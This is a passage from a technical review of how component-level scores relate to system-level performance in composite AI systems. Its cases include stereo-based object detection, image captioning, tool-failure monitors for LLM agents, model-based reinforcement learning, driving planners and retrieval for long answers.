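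The repair achieved less for Point-RCNN than this suggests. Removing the distant pedestrians also lowered its score with the *old* disparity model, from 34.42 to 30.53. A team that could choose the better training set for each version would score 34.42 with the old disparity model and 34.20 with the new one, which is no improvement. With Frustum PointNet, the same team would gain about two points, from 44.10 to 46.14. So whether an improvement is self-defeating can depend on how much freedom the engineers have when they retrain.

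The paper gives one score for each combination, with no repeated training runs or measure of spread, so we don't know how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the same models again. The drop of about one point in car detection could be chance. It appeared with both detectors, and also when the researchers scored the boxes as seen from above, but all these results depend on the same two disparity models. The pedestrian result with Point-RCNN is less likely to be chance because the change was larger, though Frustum PointNet's score in the same test barely changed.

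Using the true disparities raised every score in the table by at least 18 points over the old model. A large improvement in the upstream model can therefore help a great deal, even if a small one does harm. The researchers' choice of disparity error as the component test also matters. If they had measured depth error in metres, the old model would presumably have scored better, since it was trained on that quantity, and its advantage in car detection would have been expected.

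The experiment dates from 2021 and used detectors published in 2018 and 2019, so its scores don't indicate how well current vehicles detect objects. It still clearly shows that the effect can occur in a realistic system.

### Correcting an image-captioning system by hand

An earlier experiment held the rest of the system fixed. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied a 2015 system that captioned images in three stages. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the image. A language model, much simpler than today's and without access to the image, turned these words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then compared the captions with the image and chose one.

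The researchers had no better components to try, so they paid people to simulate improved ones. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk corrected one component's output for 1,000 images, and the researchers fed the corrections into the rest of the system, which was unchanged. Workers also rated the final captions. Without any corrections, 57.8% were satisfactory.

Correcting the detector's words alone raised the share of satisfactory captions to 68.0%, a relative gain of 18%. Correcting the language model's captions alone raised it to 59.3% (a 3% gain), and correcting the reranker's choice alone raised it to 73.6% (a 27% gain). With all the corrections together, it reached 86.9%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker, so the experiment changed which component looked most worth improving.

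These figures measure the effect of the particular corrections workers could make, which differed between components. Workers could add words to the detector's list as well as remove them, but they could only delete the language model's captions, not write new ones. A language model that wrote better captions might have helped by much more than 3%. Corrections to the reranker had a different advantage, because they changed the system's output directly, but they could not help with the 19.2% of images for which most workers found no suitable caption among the top ten.

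Some corrections made captions worse. In one image, a teddy bear wore glasses and sat on a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system wrote that a teddy bear was sitting on top of a computer. After workers removed "computer" and confirmed the other words, the caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The language model had assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, and its captions included a person instead.

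Correcting the detector's verbs did not improve the captions even on average. The share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%, and the ratings for language and common sense fell too. The drop in satisfactory captions could easily be chance, but Nushi and colleagues also describe a possible cause. The language model often couldn't form a sensible sentence from the corrected verb, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

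None of these cases meets the definition of a self-defeating improvement, because nobody retrained the language model on corrected lists. Retraining might have removed the harm.

### Entanglement

Both experiments involve entanglement, in which a component's usefulness depends on how other components behave, including their mistakes. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses the teddy bear and points out that tolerating imperfect word lists was usually the correct behaviour for the language model. Inventing an object to make a sentence more plausible is acceptable when the list may be wrong, but harmful when the list is correct.

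They also point out that the lack of specifications makes it hard to assign blame. In a conventional program, correcting one module may expose a mistake in another, but that mistake was already there, and a programmer can say which module is at fault. This is much harder in the captioning system. For another of Nushi and colleagues' images, the final caption was "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though the image showed no blender. All three components contributed to this error. The detector had listed a blender with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence.

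Kästner and colleagues add that conventional software has a milder form of the problem. Two blog plugins may each work as specified but garble a post when one edits text that the other has already changed. They conclude that testing components alone is not enough for either kind of software. Testing the whole system matters more when components are learned, and a system can contain many learned components. One version of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, had 18.

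To detect entanglement, Nushi and colleagues recommend correcting components separately and then together. If neither correction helps alone but the two together help a great deal, the components are entangled. Their own totals illustrate a difficulty with this method, since by its standard the components hardly interact. The separate corrections raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, and the combined corrections raised it by 29.1.

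Adding the gains is only one way to forecast the combined result. Applied separately, the corrections removed 24%, 4% and 37% of the unsatisfactory captions. If each removed the same share of the failures the others had left, 80.7% of captions would be satisfactory with all three in place. The actual figure was 86.9%, so by this measure the corrections reinforced one another considerably. An evaluator reporting the degree of entanglement has to state which forecast represents "no interaction".

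### Replacing part of an agent

The captioning system always ran its components in the same order. An agent instead chooses each step based on the previous ones, so replacing one component can change every later step. An agent's developers also often change the rule for making a decision and what happens after the decision at the same time.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tests whether adding a monitor helps AI agents that rely on tools such as price lookups and booking services. These tools sometimes return a wrong result in the normal format, such as a negative price. The monitor compares each result with patterns from error-free runs. When a result breaks a pattern, the monitor attaches a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the note. On 80 workflows with deliberate faults, four language models completed 35 of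 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with it, a gain of 17.2 percentage points (95% interval 11.3 to 23.4).

This is good evidence that the whole package helps when tools fail in these ways. It doesn't establish whether the credit belongs to the detection of faults or to the list of tools, and a developer who wants to improve the package needs to know. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, provide a way to separate the two. Let d be the decision rule, here the rule for when to attach a note, and let r be the response policy, which covers the content of the note and the actions it makes available. Let μ(d, r) be the average task result with that combination. With 0 for old and 1 for new, the effect of the package is

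μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀).

Adding and subtracting μ(d₀, r₁), the result of the old rule with the new response, gives

[μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₁)] + [μ(d₀, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of the rule under the new response, and the second is the effect of the response under the old rule.

The split depends on which intermediate combination the tester uses. Suppose an old rule attaches notes only to error messages, a new rule also checks values, and the new response adds a list of tools to the note. Suppose also that agents complete 40% of tasks with the old rule and old response, 45% with the old rule and new response, 42% with the new rule and old response, and 60% with both changes. By the formula above, the rule accounts for 15 points of the 20-point gain and the response for 5. If the tester instead uses the new rule with the old response as the intermediate combination, the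 rule accounts for 2 points and the response for 18. Both calculations are correct. The new rule helps mainly when its notes include the list, and a tester can discover this only by running all four combinations.

The formula also fails to separate the effects when the old system never issues a note. The contents of a note can't matter if no note appears, so μ(d₀, r₁) equals μ(d₀, r₀) and the response effect is zero. In the main experiment on the monitor, the formula would attribute all 17.2 points to the rule, even if notes at random moments would have worked equally well. To measure a detector's value, testers therefore have to compare it with another way of deciding when to issue notes, while keeping the notes' contents the same. If the claim is that the detector picks the right moments, the number of notes must be the same too.

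### A placebo for warnings

Panthi and Abdelfattah ran a similar comparison on 57 further workflows with two models, or 114 runs per version. Every note contained the same general warning and the usual list of tools. In one version, the software attached the note to the suspicious result. In the placebo version, it held the note until the next result in which the detector found nothing wrong.

Agents completed 33 of the 114 runs with correctly timed notes, 32 with the placebo and 26 without notes. The difference due to timing is 0.88 percentage points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14), so there was no sign that timing matters. The researchers estimate that a design of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more. The interval suggests that any effect is smaller than this, but it depends on only 11 of the 114 pairs, those in which one version completed the workflow and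 the other failed.

The list of tools did make a difference. In another comparison on the same workflows, the researchers attached a note to every result. Agents completed 43 of 114 runs when the notes included the list and 30 when they contained only a warning, a difference of 11.4 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 20.2). Agents completed 29 without any notes, so the warning alone had almost no effect.

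Zhang and Chang explain that the 5.8-point difference between this gain of 11.4 points and the package's 17.2 cannot be credited to the detector, because the two gains come from different workflows and different sets of models. One experiment also issued notes only when the detector found a fault, while the other issued them constantly. They also point out that the placebo tested the timing of notes but not the selection of runs, because its notes went to the same runs that the detector had selected, only slightly later. Testing selection would require issuing the same number of notes in randomly chosen runs.

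One experiment replaced the detector itself. In offline tests, a simple detector based on published data formats caught 55% of faults and raised false alarms on 18% of sound results. The learned detector caught about 80% and raised false alarms on 1.4%. Yet agents completed 25 of 80 workflows with the learned detector and 21 with the simple one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.42). They completed 13 with neither. Replacing the detector also changed the response, because the learned detector's notes usually listed several tools and the simple detector's seldom did.

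These experiments show why step 5 of the procedure matters. The researchers ran one of their models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, twice on the same 57 workflows without notes, at the setting that minimises randomness. It completed 12 the first time and 17 the second, a difference of almost nine percentage points with no change to the system.

### Rescued and disrupted tasks

A monitor can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. Zhang and Chang express the net effect with a simple formula. If f is the share of tasks that fail without the new component, g the share of those failures that it rescues, and h the share of successes that it disrupts, then

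change in success rate = f·g − (1 − f)·h.

In the main experiment by Panthi and Abdelfattah, 285 of 320 runs failed without the monitor. With it, 62 of these succeeded, but 7 of the 35 runs that had succeeded without it failed. So f is 0.89, g is 0.22 and h is 0.20, and the formula gives the gain of 17 points. They also tested the monitor on customer service tasks for an online shop, with a fault that made order totals inconsistent. Without the monitor, only 15 of 50 tasks failed. The monitor rescued 9 of them, a much higher share than in the main experiment, but it also turned 9 of the 35 successes into failures, so the net effect was zero. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, a component can rescue a larger share of failures in one system than in another and contribute less there, because there are more successes to disrupt.

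The effect of a warning also depends on what the agent can do after it. Zhang and Chang describe RestartSmart, a method for restarting coding agents that are likely to fail. With no intervention, the agent solved 66.6% of tasks. Restarting it with its earlier edits raised this to 71.8%, while restarting it from scratch gave 66.8%. Both restarts used the same warning rule, so nearly all the benefit depended on keeping the edits.

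### What the studies of agents report

These cases come from a review by Zhang and Chang. They searched the literature in September 2026 and identified 348 studies of replaceable decision components in agents, such as those that select tools, choose a model or decide when to stop. For closer analysis, they compiled 94 records, each describing a comparison or a diagnostic result, from 42 studies.

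Only 33 of the 94 records compare how well agents completed the task. Another 49 compare something narrower, such as whether the right tool appeared in a list or whether a plan looked correct before anyone executed it. The other 12 are diagnostic results that don't compare a replacement with an alternative under the same conditions.

Of the 33 task comparisons, 14 report an interval or statistical test for the difference. Nine of these favour the new component, one shows that it is not worse by more than a margin set in advance, three are inconclusive, and one favours the alternative. The other 19 report neither, and 13 of them favour the new component. Only nine of the 33 comparisons document that the response policy stayed the same, which means that few of the gains can be attributed to the decision rule.

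In two of those nine, the system performed worse with the component that scored better on its own. One setting of SchemaRouter, which selects the data fields an agent receives, chose fields more accurately than the alternative (an F1 of 0.75 against 0.59), but the agent's answers were less accurate with it (0.56 against 0.71). The tool retriever COLT found more of the relevant tools than another retriever, but agents that used it succeeded slightly less often.

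A component score can also mislead because it leaves out some tasks. Zhang and Chang cite BoR, which gives an agent a shortlist of tools that varies in length. When the list included the right tool, the agent chose it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a fixed list of five. But its accuracy over all tasks was lower, at 71.7% compared with 73.3%. The first two percentages cover different sets of tasks, because the two kinds of list included the right tool for different tasks.

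None of these counts measures how often decoupling occurs. Two out of nine is not an estimate of the rate, because Zhang and Chang did not select their records at random. They added 30 of the 94 records to check claims in drafts of their own article, and they decline to estimate the rate themselves. The coding is also uncertain, because language models did much of it and no second person independently checked the judgments on individual records. Estimating the rate would require comparable component and system scores for many versions, chosen without regard to their scores.

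## Comparing component scores with system scores across many versions

In a correlation study, researchers make many versions of one component, score each on the component's own test, and run each in the same system. They check whether the versions that did better on the test also produced better systems. A replacement test can show that a better component made one system worse. It can't show whether that case was an exception, but a correlation study with enough versions can.

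### Rank correlation

Suppose a team has five retrievers and tries each in the same question-answering system.

| Retriever | Needed passages found | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52% |
| B | 70% | 58% |
| C | 75% | 61% |
| D | 80% | 70% |
| E | 90% | 67% |

Retriever E finds the most passages, but the system answers more questions correctly with D. A pair that the two scores rank in opposite orders is called an inversion. The two scores rank each of the other nine pairs in the same order.

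A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. Kendall's τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of inverted pairs, divided by the number of all pairs, which here gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between each version's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

D and E each differ by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Both measures equal 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Values near 0 mean that the two orders are only weakly related. Many studies report Pearson's r instead, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line and so depends on the size of the differences. For these retrievers r is 0.89.

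None of these numbers measures how well a forecast predicts the system's level. If the system's accuracy were 20 points lower with every retriever, all three would stay the same. They also don't show where in the ranking the inversions are. If A and B had changed places instead of D and E, ρ would still be 0.9, but a team that chose the retriever with the best component score would have got the best system. With the scores in the table, that team gets a system that scores 67% instead of 70%.

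### Objective mismatch

The best-known correlation study of a composite system comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. A model-based agent has two main components. A dynamics model predicts the next state of the environment from its current state and the agent's action. A planner uses those predictions to compare sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. The two components pursue different quantities:

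model: choose θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

planner: choose the actions a to maximise E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)].

Here s is a state, s′ the state that followed it, r the reward and θ the model's weights. The first line is the log-likelihood, which doesn't contain the reward and is high when the model gave high probability to what happened.

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues coined the term "objective mismatch" for optimising one quantity in the hope of improving another that does not reliably improve with it. They traced this practice to system identification, a branch of engineering in which people fit a model to data from the whole range of possible states and then use it for any task. A reinforcement-learning agent has much less data, and most of it comes from states on the way to one goal.

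To measure the mismatch, the researchers collected 1,000 dynamics models for cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, and 2,400 for half cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal must run. All the models came from PETS, a widely used method. For each model, they averaged the reward over ten trials and calculated the log-likelihood on three datasets. The table gives the correlations between likelihood and reward.

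| Data used to score the model | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by the agent itself, after it had solved the task | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points spread over all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

If better prediction always meant better control, every number would be close to 1. The spread-out data gave little or no indication of the reward on cartpole, presumably because most of those points lie in states that a competent agent never visits. The agent's own runs are closer to the inputs that the model receives inside the system, and on both tasks they predicted the reward better than the spread-out data did. The figure for the half cheetah's expert data is low because some of the agents failed early in a run and couldn't recover, which split the rewards into two clusters.

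Lambert and colleagues also followed individual cartpole models through training. The reward peaked and began to fall while the prediction error on held-out data was still slowly improving. A developer who trained until prediction was at its best would therefore have ended up with a worse controller.

They then searched for a model that predicts well but leads to poor control. They started with a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, where the maximum is about 180. An optimiser repeatedly altered the network's last layer, about 1% of its weights, to lower the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood on held-out data. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The planner's choices with the two models looked similar except for a spike at one moment. This proves that likelihood does not determine the reward, even approximately. The correlations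 are better evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers had to search for this model and the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces ones like it.

Two further results support the explanation that the models were accurate in the wrong places. When the researchers gave more weight to training examples near an expert's path, the agent learned cartpole from less data, although this weighting requires knowing a good path in advance. And when Lambert and colleagues scored models on unbroken stretches of a run instead of shuffled single steps, likelihood and reward correlated somewhat more strongly. A planner relies on whole sequences of predictions, so a test on sequences is closer to how the system uses the model.

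### The case for accurate models

The experiments covered one method and two simulated tasks, and some of them covered only cartpole. There is also a theoretical argument on the other side, which Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It is a result known as the simulation lemma, and it limits how far the reward that an agent expects under its model can differ from the reward it really gets:

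|expected − real| ≤ (√2 · γ · R_max / (1 − γ)²) · (√ε_M + 2√ε_π).

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. ε_M is the model's average error on its training data, and ε_π measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the behaviour that produced that data. The difference shrinks to zero if ε_M and ε_π both do.

The guarantee is informative only for very accurate models. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, and rewards between 0 and R_max, the total reward can't exceed 100 R_max, so the bound is uninformative unless its right-hand side is below that. Even if the agent behaves exactly as in its data, this requires ε_M to be less than about 0.00005. The lemma explains why a nearly perfect model is good enough, but it can't be used to predict which of two ordinary models will give the better agent, which was the question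 in the correlation study.

Wei and colleagues call the relationship between model learning and planning "highly nuanced", citing work that found diminishing returns from more accurate models. They also note that, in Bayesian theory, learning from single steps is optimal if the agent fully accounts for its uncertainty about the model, though doing so is generally too hard to compute. Their survey covers 46 papers on mismatch but includes only those that propose a remedy, so the count reflects interest in the problem rather than how often it does harm. Two of the survey's five authors also wrote the original study.

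Other researchers have reached the same diagnosis. *Mismatched No More*, which proposes training the model and the agent jointly, points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Evers (2026), in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, still treats planners' exploitation of model errors as a problem to solve.

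The mismatch may matter more when the task changes. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), it is often acceptable when an agent has a single task, but critical when the environment changes. Lambert and colleagues saw a small version of this with models that had learned to balance the pole at the centre of the track. The models also worked for nearby positions, but the reward fell as the target moved to positions the training data covered less well.

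### Detection scores and simulated driving

In driving, researchers disagree about which component test to use. Mean average precision treats every object alike, so some researchers have proposed judging a detector by its effect on a planner. One such measure, the planning KL-divergence (2020), runs a planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and compares the two forecasts of the car's path. Missing a van that has no influence on the car's path therefore barely changes the detector's score.

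The argument is plausible, but Schreier, Renz and colleagues observed in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) that nobody who proposed such a measure had shown that it correlates with driving performance better than average precision does. They trained eight types of laser-based detector and kept one version of each from halfway through training and another from the end. They tested each of the 16 detectors on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the same tracker, planner and controls. The driving score combined the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives the absolute values of the Pearson correlations.

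| Detector measure | With driving score | With number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average orientation similarity | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Displacement of the path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The nuScenes score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The two planner-based measures give the displacement between the path planned from the detector's output and the path planned from the true objects.

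Average precision did better than both planner-based measures, by a clear margin for collisions. For the driving score, it led average displacement by only 0.02, and orientation similarity, another detection measure, did worse than average displacement. With 16 detectors, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.93 for a correlation of 0.805, so the order of the first few rows could easily change with other detectors. The 16 detectors also came in pairs from the same training runs, so they are less informative than 16 unrelated ones.

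The study tested displacement, not the KL-divergence, and used only one planner, so it doesn't refute the 2020 proposal. It does show that including the planner doesn't necessarily make a measure better at predicting driving. Displacement may have been no better because it counts every metre equally, whether the planned path moves towards an empty lane or a cyclist.

The best component score also depends on which system score it is meant to predict. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell. They suggest that the weighting rewards cautious cars, which collide less often but complete less of the route.

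All these correlations use in-system scores, because the researchers scored the detectors on recordings of the same drives that produced the driving scores. Someone who scores a detector on a public image collection before building the car should expect a weaker correlation. Where detection measures do predict driving scores, using them saves a lot of time. Calculating them took about four minutes per detector, while driving all the routes took three days.

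### The same planner with and without feedback

Researchers can also test a planner in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene, and an evaluator scores the path. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planned path, so the planner's output affects its next input. Both tests use the same component, so a difference between the results should come from this feedback and not from how several components interact.

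*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for eight planning methods on two benchmarks. NAVSIM is the open-loop test. Its score multiplies the results for avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of the results for progress, comfort and time to collision. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA.

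| Method | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

Spearman's ρ is 0.90 and Kendall's τ is 0.79, with three inversions among the 28 pairs. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, did far worse. Wang and colleagues report a ρ of −0.36 between this distance and the driving score for seven methods, although the ρ calculated from the numbers they list is −0.14. A useful distance measure would have a ρ close to −1, since a smaller distance is better.

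The two benchmarks differ in more than feedback. NAVSIM uses recordings of real traffic, in which other vehicles keep to their recorded paths whatever the car does, while vehicles in Bench2Drive react to the car. The benchmarks also score driving by different rules, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a method's two results may come from different networks or training data. Running one planner with and without feedback in the same simulator would isolate the effect of feedback better.

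Two of the inversions involve SafeDrive, which was best at avoiding collisions and staying on the road but only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalises driving too slowly. Their own data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive scored 84.3 for progress, more than Hydra-NeXt (81.8) and VADv2 (82.3), which both drove better in closed loop. Wang and colleagues also say that the version of the Bench2Drive rules used for these scores reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. Their second explanation is that small errors accumulate over a long route. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found when their planner repeated a small speed error in every new plan, but it can't be tested with the eight pairs of scores.

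### Retrieval scores and the completeness of answers

For systems that retrieve documents, the closest equivalent is *Beyond Relevance*, a study by Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) of long answers that draw on many sources. They built 15 retrievers by pairing each of five search methods with one of two rerankers or none. They scored each retriever alone and then put it into four systems, all of which used the same language model. They scored the systems on answer coverage. Assessors list the facts that a complete answer should include, and coverage is the share of those facts that the answer states with a citation to a document that contains them.

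They scored the retrievers in two main ways. A relevance score rewards a retriever for ranking relevant documents highly. A coverage score rewards it for retrieving documents that contain the listed facts, with less credit for facts already found in a higher-ranked document. The coverage score is closer to the system's purpose, since five relevant articles that repeat one another add little to a report.

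The table gives Pearson correlations with answer coverage on NeuCLIR24, a set of 19 report requests about news in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The last column uses relevance scores from a different benchmark with shorter questions.

| How the system searches | Coverage score | Relevance score | Relevance score, other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Three queries | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
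| Ten queries | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Repeated searches to fill gaps | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Samuel and colleagues conclude that retrieval scores predict answer coverage best when the two objectives match. The coverage score predicted it better than the relevance scores did in systems with ten queries or repeated searches, but not in those with one query, where the least closely matched score had the highest correlation. The coverage score's advantage is clearer for individual requests. With one query, its correlation with answer coverage over all combinations of request and retriever was 0.56, against 0.14 for relevance.

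The systems differ more consistently than the scores do. The component test and the simplest system both give the retriever the original request. In the other systems, a language model writes new queries, and the most elaborate system also reads the results, looks for gaps and searches again. Its retriever therefore receives queries that the component test never included, and the language model can partly make up for a weak retriever. Replacing the weakest retriever with the one that had the best coverage score raised answer coverage from 0.449 to 0.568 with one query, but only from 0.570 to 0.599 with ten.

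Depending less on the retriever did not always make the answers better. Average coverage was 0.56 with one query, 0.60 with ten and 0.54 with repeated searches.

Samuel and colleagues ran a similar test with video, putting ten video retrievers into one system that writes articles about major events. Better retrieval went with more accurate articles (r of about 0.65), but the relationship with coverage was reversed (r between −0.54 and −0.68 on the same collection). Adding a reranker improved all five basic retrievers but reduced the articles' coverage with four of them. The researchers suspect that the language model already had information about these events and used the videos mainly to check facts. The differences in coverage were small, with scores ranging only from 86.6% to 90.9%.

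### How a high correlation can mislead

With few versions, chance can produce a high correlation. Five versions can be ranked in 120 ways, and 5 of these give a ρ of at least 0.9, so two unrelated scores would agree this well in about one study in 24. For Wang and colleagues' eight methods, chance alone is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002), but the usual approximation gives an interval of about 0.55 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be anywhere from moderate to close to perfect.

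A correlation also depends on how much the versions differ in quality. A few very weak versions can produce most of it, because almost any test will separate a bad component from a good one. Leaving the three lowest-scoring planners out of Wang and colleagues' table lowers ρ from 0.90 to 0.60. The effect is larger in the retrieval study. For the system with one query, the scores that Samuel and colleagues publish for all 15 retrievers reproduce their correlation of 0.81. Without the four retrievers that have the lowest coverage scores, the correlation among the other 11 is −0.14. The coverage score shows which retrievers to avoid, but it does not predict which of the better ones will produce more complete answers.

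A useful measure can also correlate weakly with system performance because the versions compared have similar scores on it. In Wang and colleagues' data, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions has a ρ of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving, but it ranges only from 97.8 to 99.5. The measure hardly distinguishes between these eight planners, so the low correlation doesn't show that collisions are unimportant. The measure would still identify a planner that crashed in a third of the scenes. Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across different families. A developer should therefore look for a study whose versions resemble the ones they are considering.

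Most developers want to know which version to use, so they can calculate how much system performance they would lose by choosing the version with the best component score. In the driving study, the planner with the best NAVSIM score has a driving score of 83.0, about six points below the highest driving score of 89.2. Part of that gap may be noise, because repeated runs of one planner can differ by about five points. In the one-query retrieval system, the retriever with the best coverage score ranks tenth out of 15 for answer coverage, at 0.568 compared with a best of 0.611. Both losses can occur even when component and system scores have a correlation above 0.8.

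Researchers can also go wrong by correlating scores across questions instead of versions. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tested one company's question-answering system on 96 questions. One retrieval measure had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with people's ratings of the answers, which he considered too high to reflect retrieval alone. To show the problem, he describes a hypothetical measure based only on how easy each question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the measure would correlate with the ratings, but it would give every system the same score and couldn't help anyone choose between them. Brabant recommends using at least two systems. With several, researchers can calculate the correlation across systems for each question and average the results, which removes most of the effect of difficulty. The figure of 0.56 for individual requests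 in the retrieval study pools different requests, so their difficulty may have contributed to it.

Finally, the two scores may not be independent. Wang and colleagues list the developers' own paper as the source of both results for six of the eight planners. Some developers also train on the NAVSIM formula. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that generates many possible paths and picks one with a learned scorer, which is trained to predict the NAVSIM score itself. Such a planner may do better on NAVSIM than other planners that drive equally well in closed loop. As more developers train this way, an old correlation between the two scores becomes a less reliable guide to new planners.

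The same problem arises when researchers design a measure after seeing the system scores. Wang and colleagues propose a simpler open-loop score that uses only collisions, staying on the road and progress, and it also reaches a ρ of 0.90. But they chose and tested it on the same eight methods, and they recommend testing it again as more results appear. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the component measure before calculating the correlation on versions not used to choose it.

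## Checking whether a component's objective agrees with the system's objective

Correlation studies compare versions of a component that developers have already trained. A developer who is about to train a component needs to know whether raising its objective will also raise the system's. The developer can check this before training by comparing how the two objectives rank the outputs that the component might produce.

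### Private utility and world utility

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, studied this problem at NASA for systems of many learning agents with little central control, such as communication networks and satellite constellations. Each agent learns to increase its own reward, and the designer must choose rewards so that this learning also improves the whole system. A bad choice can lead to a tragedy of the commons, in which each agent gains but the system gets worse. Wolpert and Tumer point out that the designer has more freedom than a regulator, who can only add penalties to the goals people already have.

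In the theory of collectives, which grew out of this work, each agent tries to increase its private utility g. For a trained component, g is the training objective. The world utility G is a measure of how good the joint behaviour of all the agents is, so it corresponds to the system's objective.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call a system "factored" if g and G always rank an agent's possible moves in the same order while the other agents' moves stay fixed. Their formal definition uses a quantity they call intelligence, the share of an agent's possible moves that are no better than the one it made:

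N_U(z) = ∫ Θ[U(z) − U(z′)] dμ(z′).

z is the joint move of all the agents, z′ runs over the joint moves that differ from z only in this agent's part, and μ sets how much each z′ counts. Θ is 1 if the number in brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. U can be g or G, and the system is factored if both give the same intelligence for every agent and every joint move. If every agent in a factored system has found its best move given what the others do, no agent can raise G by changing only its own move, but two agents might still raise it by changing their moves together.

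### A worked example

Separately trained components will rarely meet such a strict condition, so a graded measure is more useful. One such measure is factoredness, the share of pairs of possible outputs that the component's objective and the system's objective rank in the same order.

In a constructed example, a retriever can return one of three sets of passages for a question. The retriever's training objective is relevance, and the system's objective is answer quality. Everything except the passages stays fixed, including the question and the reader.

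| Retriever's output | Relevance | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both objectives rank A above C and B above C. They disagree about A and B, because A is more relevant but B leads to a better answer. Two of the three pairs agree, so factoredness is 2/3. Kendall's τ for the same outputs is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Without ties, τ is twice the factoredness minus one, so a factoredness of 1/2 means there is no rank correlation between the objectives. They tend to conflict only when factoredness is below 1/2.

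If training moves the retriever from C to B, answer quality rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Further training moves it to A, and quality falls to 0.6. The single disagreement matters a lot because it concerns the two most relevant outputs, and training pushes the retriever towards the most relevant one. As with a rank correlation, an evaluator should therefore also report how much answer quality is lost by choosing the output that scores best on the component's objective, here 0.2.

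The result also depends on the rest of the system. With a different reader, A might lead to an answer quality of 0.85, and then all three pairs would agree. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the check when another component changes.

To run the check on a real system, an evaluator needs a system objective that can be computed, and must be able to replace one component's output while holding the rest of the system fixed. The evaluator then runs everything downstream of that output, several times if the downstream components behave randomly. Someone who can only use the finished product from outside can't do this. The evaluator should also cover many questions and choose outputs similar to those that training is likely to produce. Each comparison uses two outputs for the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't inflate the agreement.

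### Why agreement is not enough

Training may still fail to reach the objective in a factored system. A designer can make any system factored by rewarding every component with the system's score, an arrangement called a team game, but the components may then learn very little.

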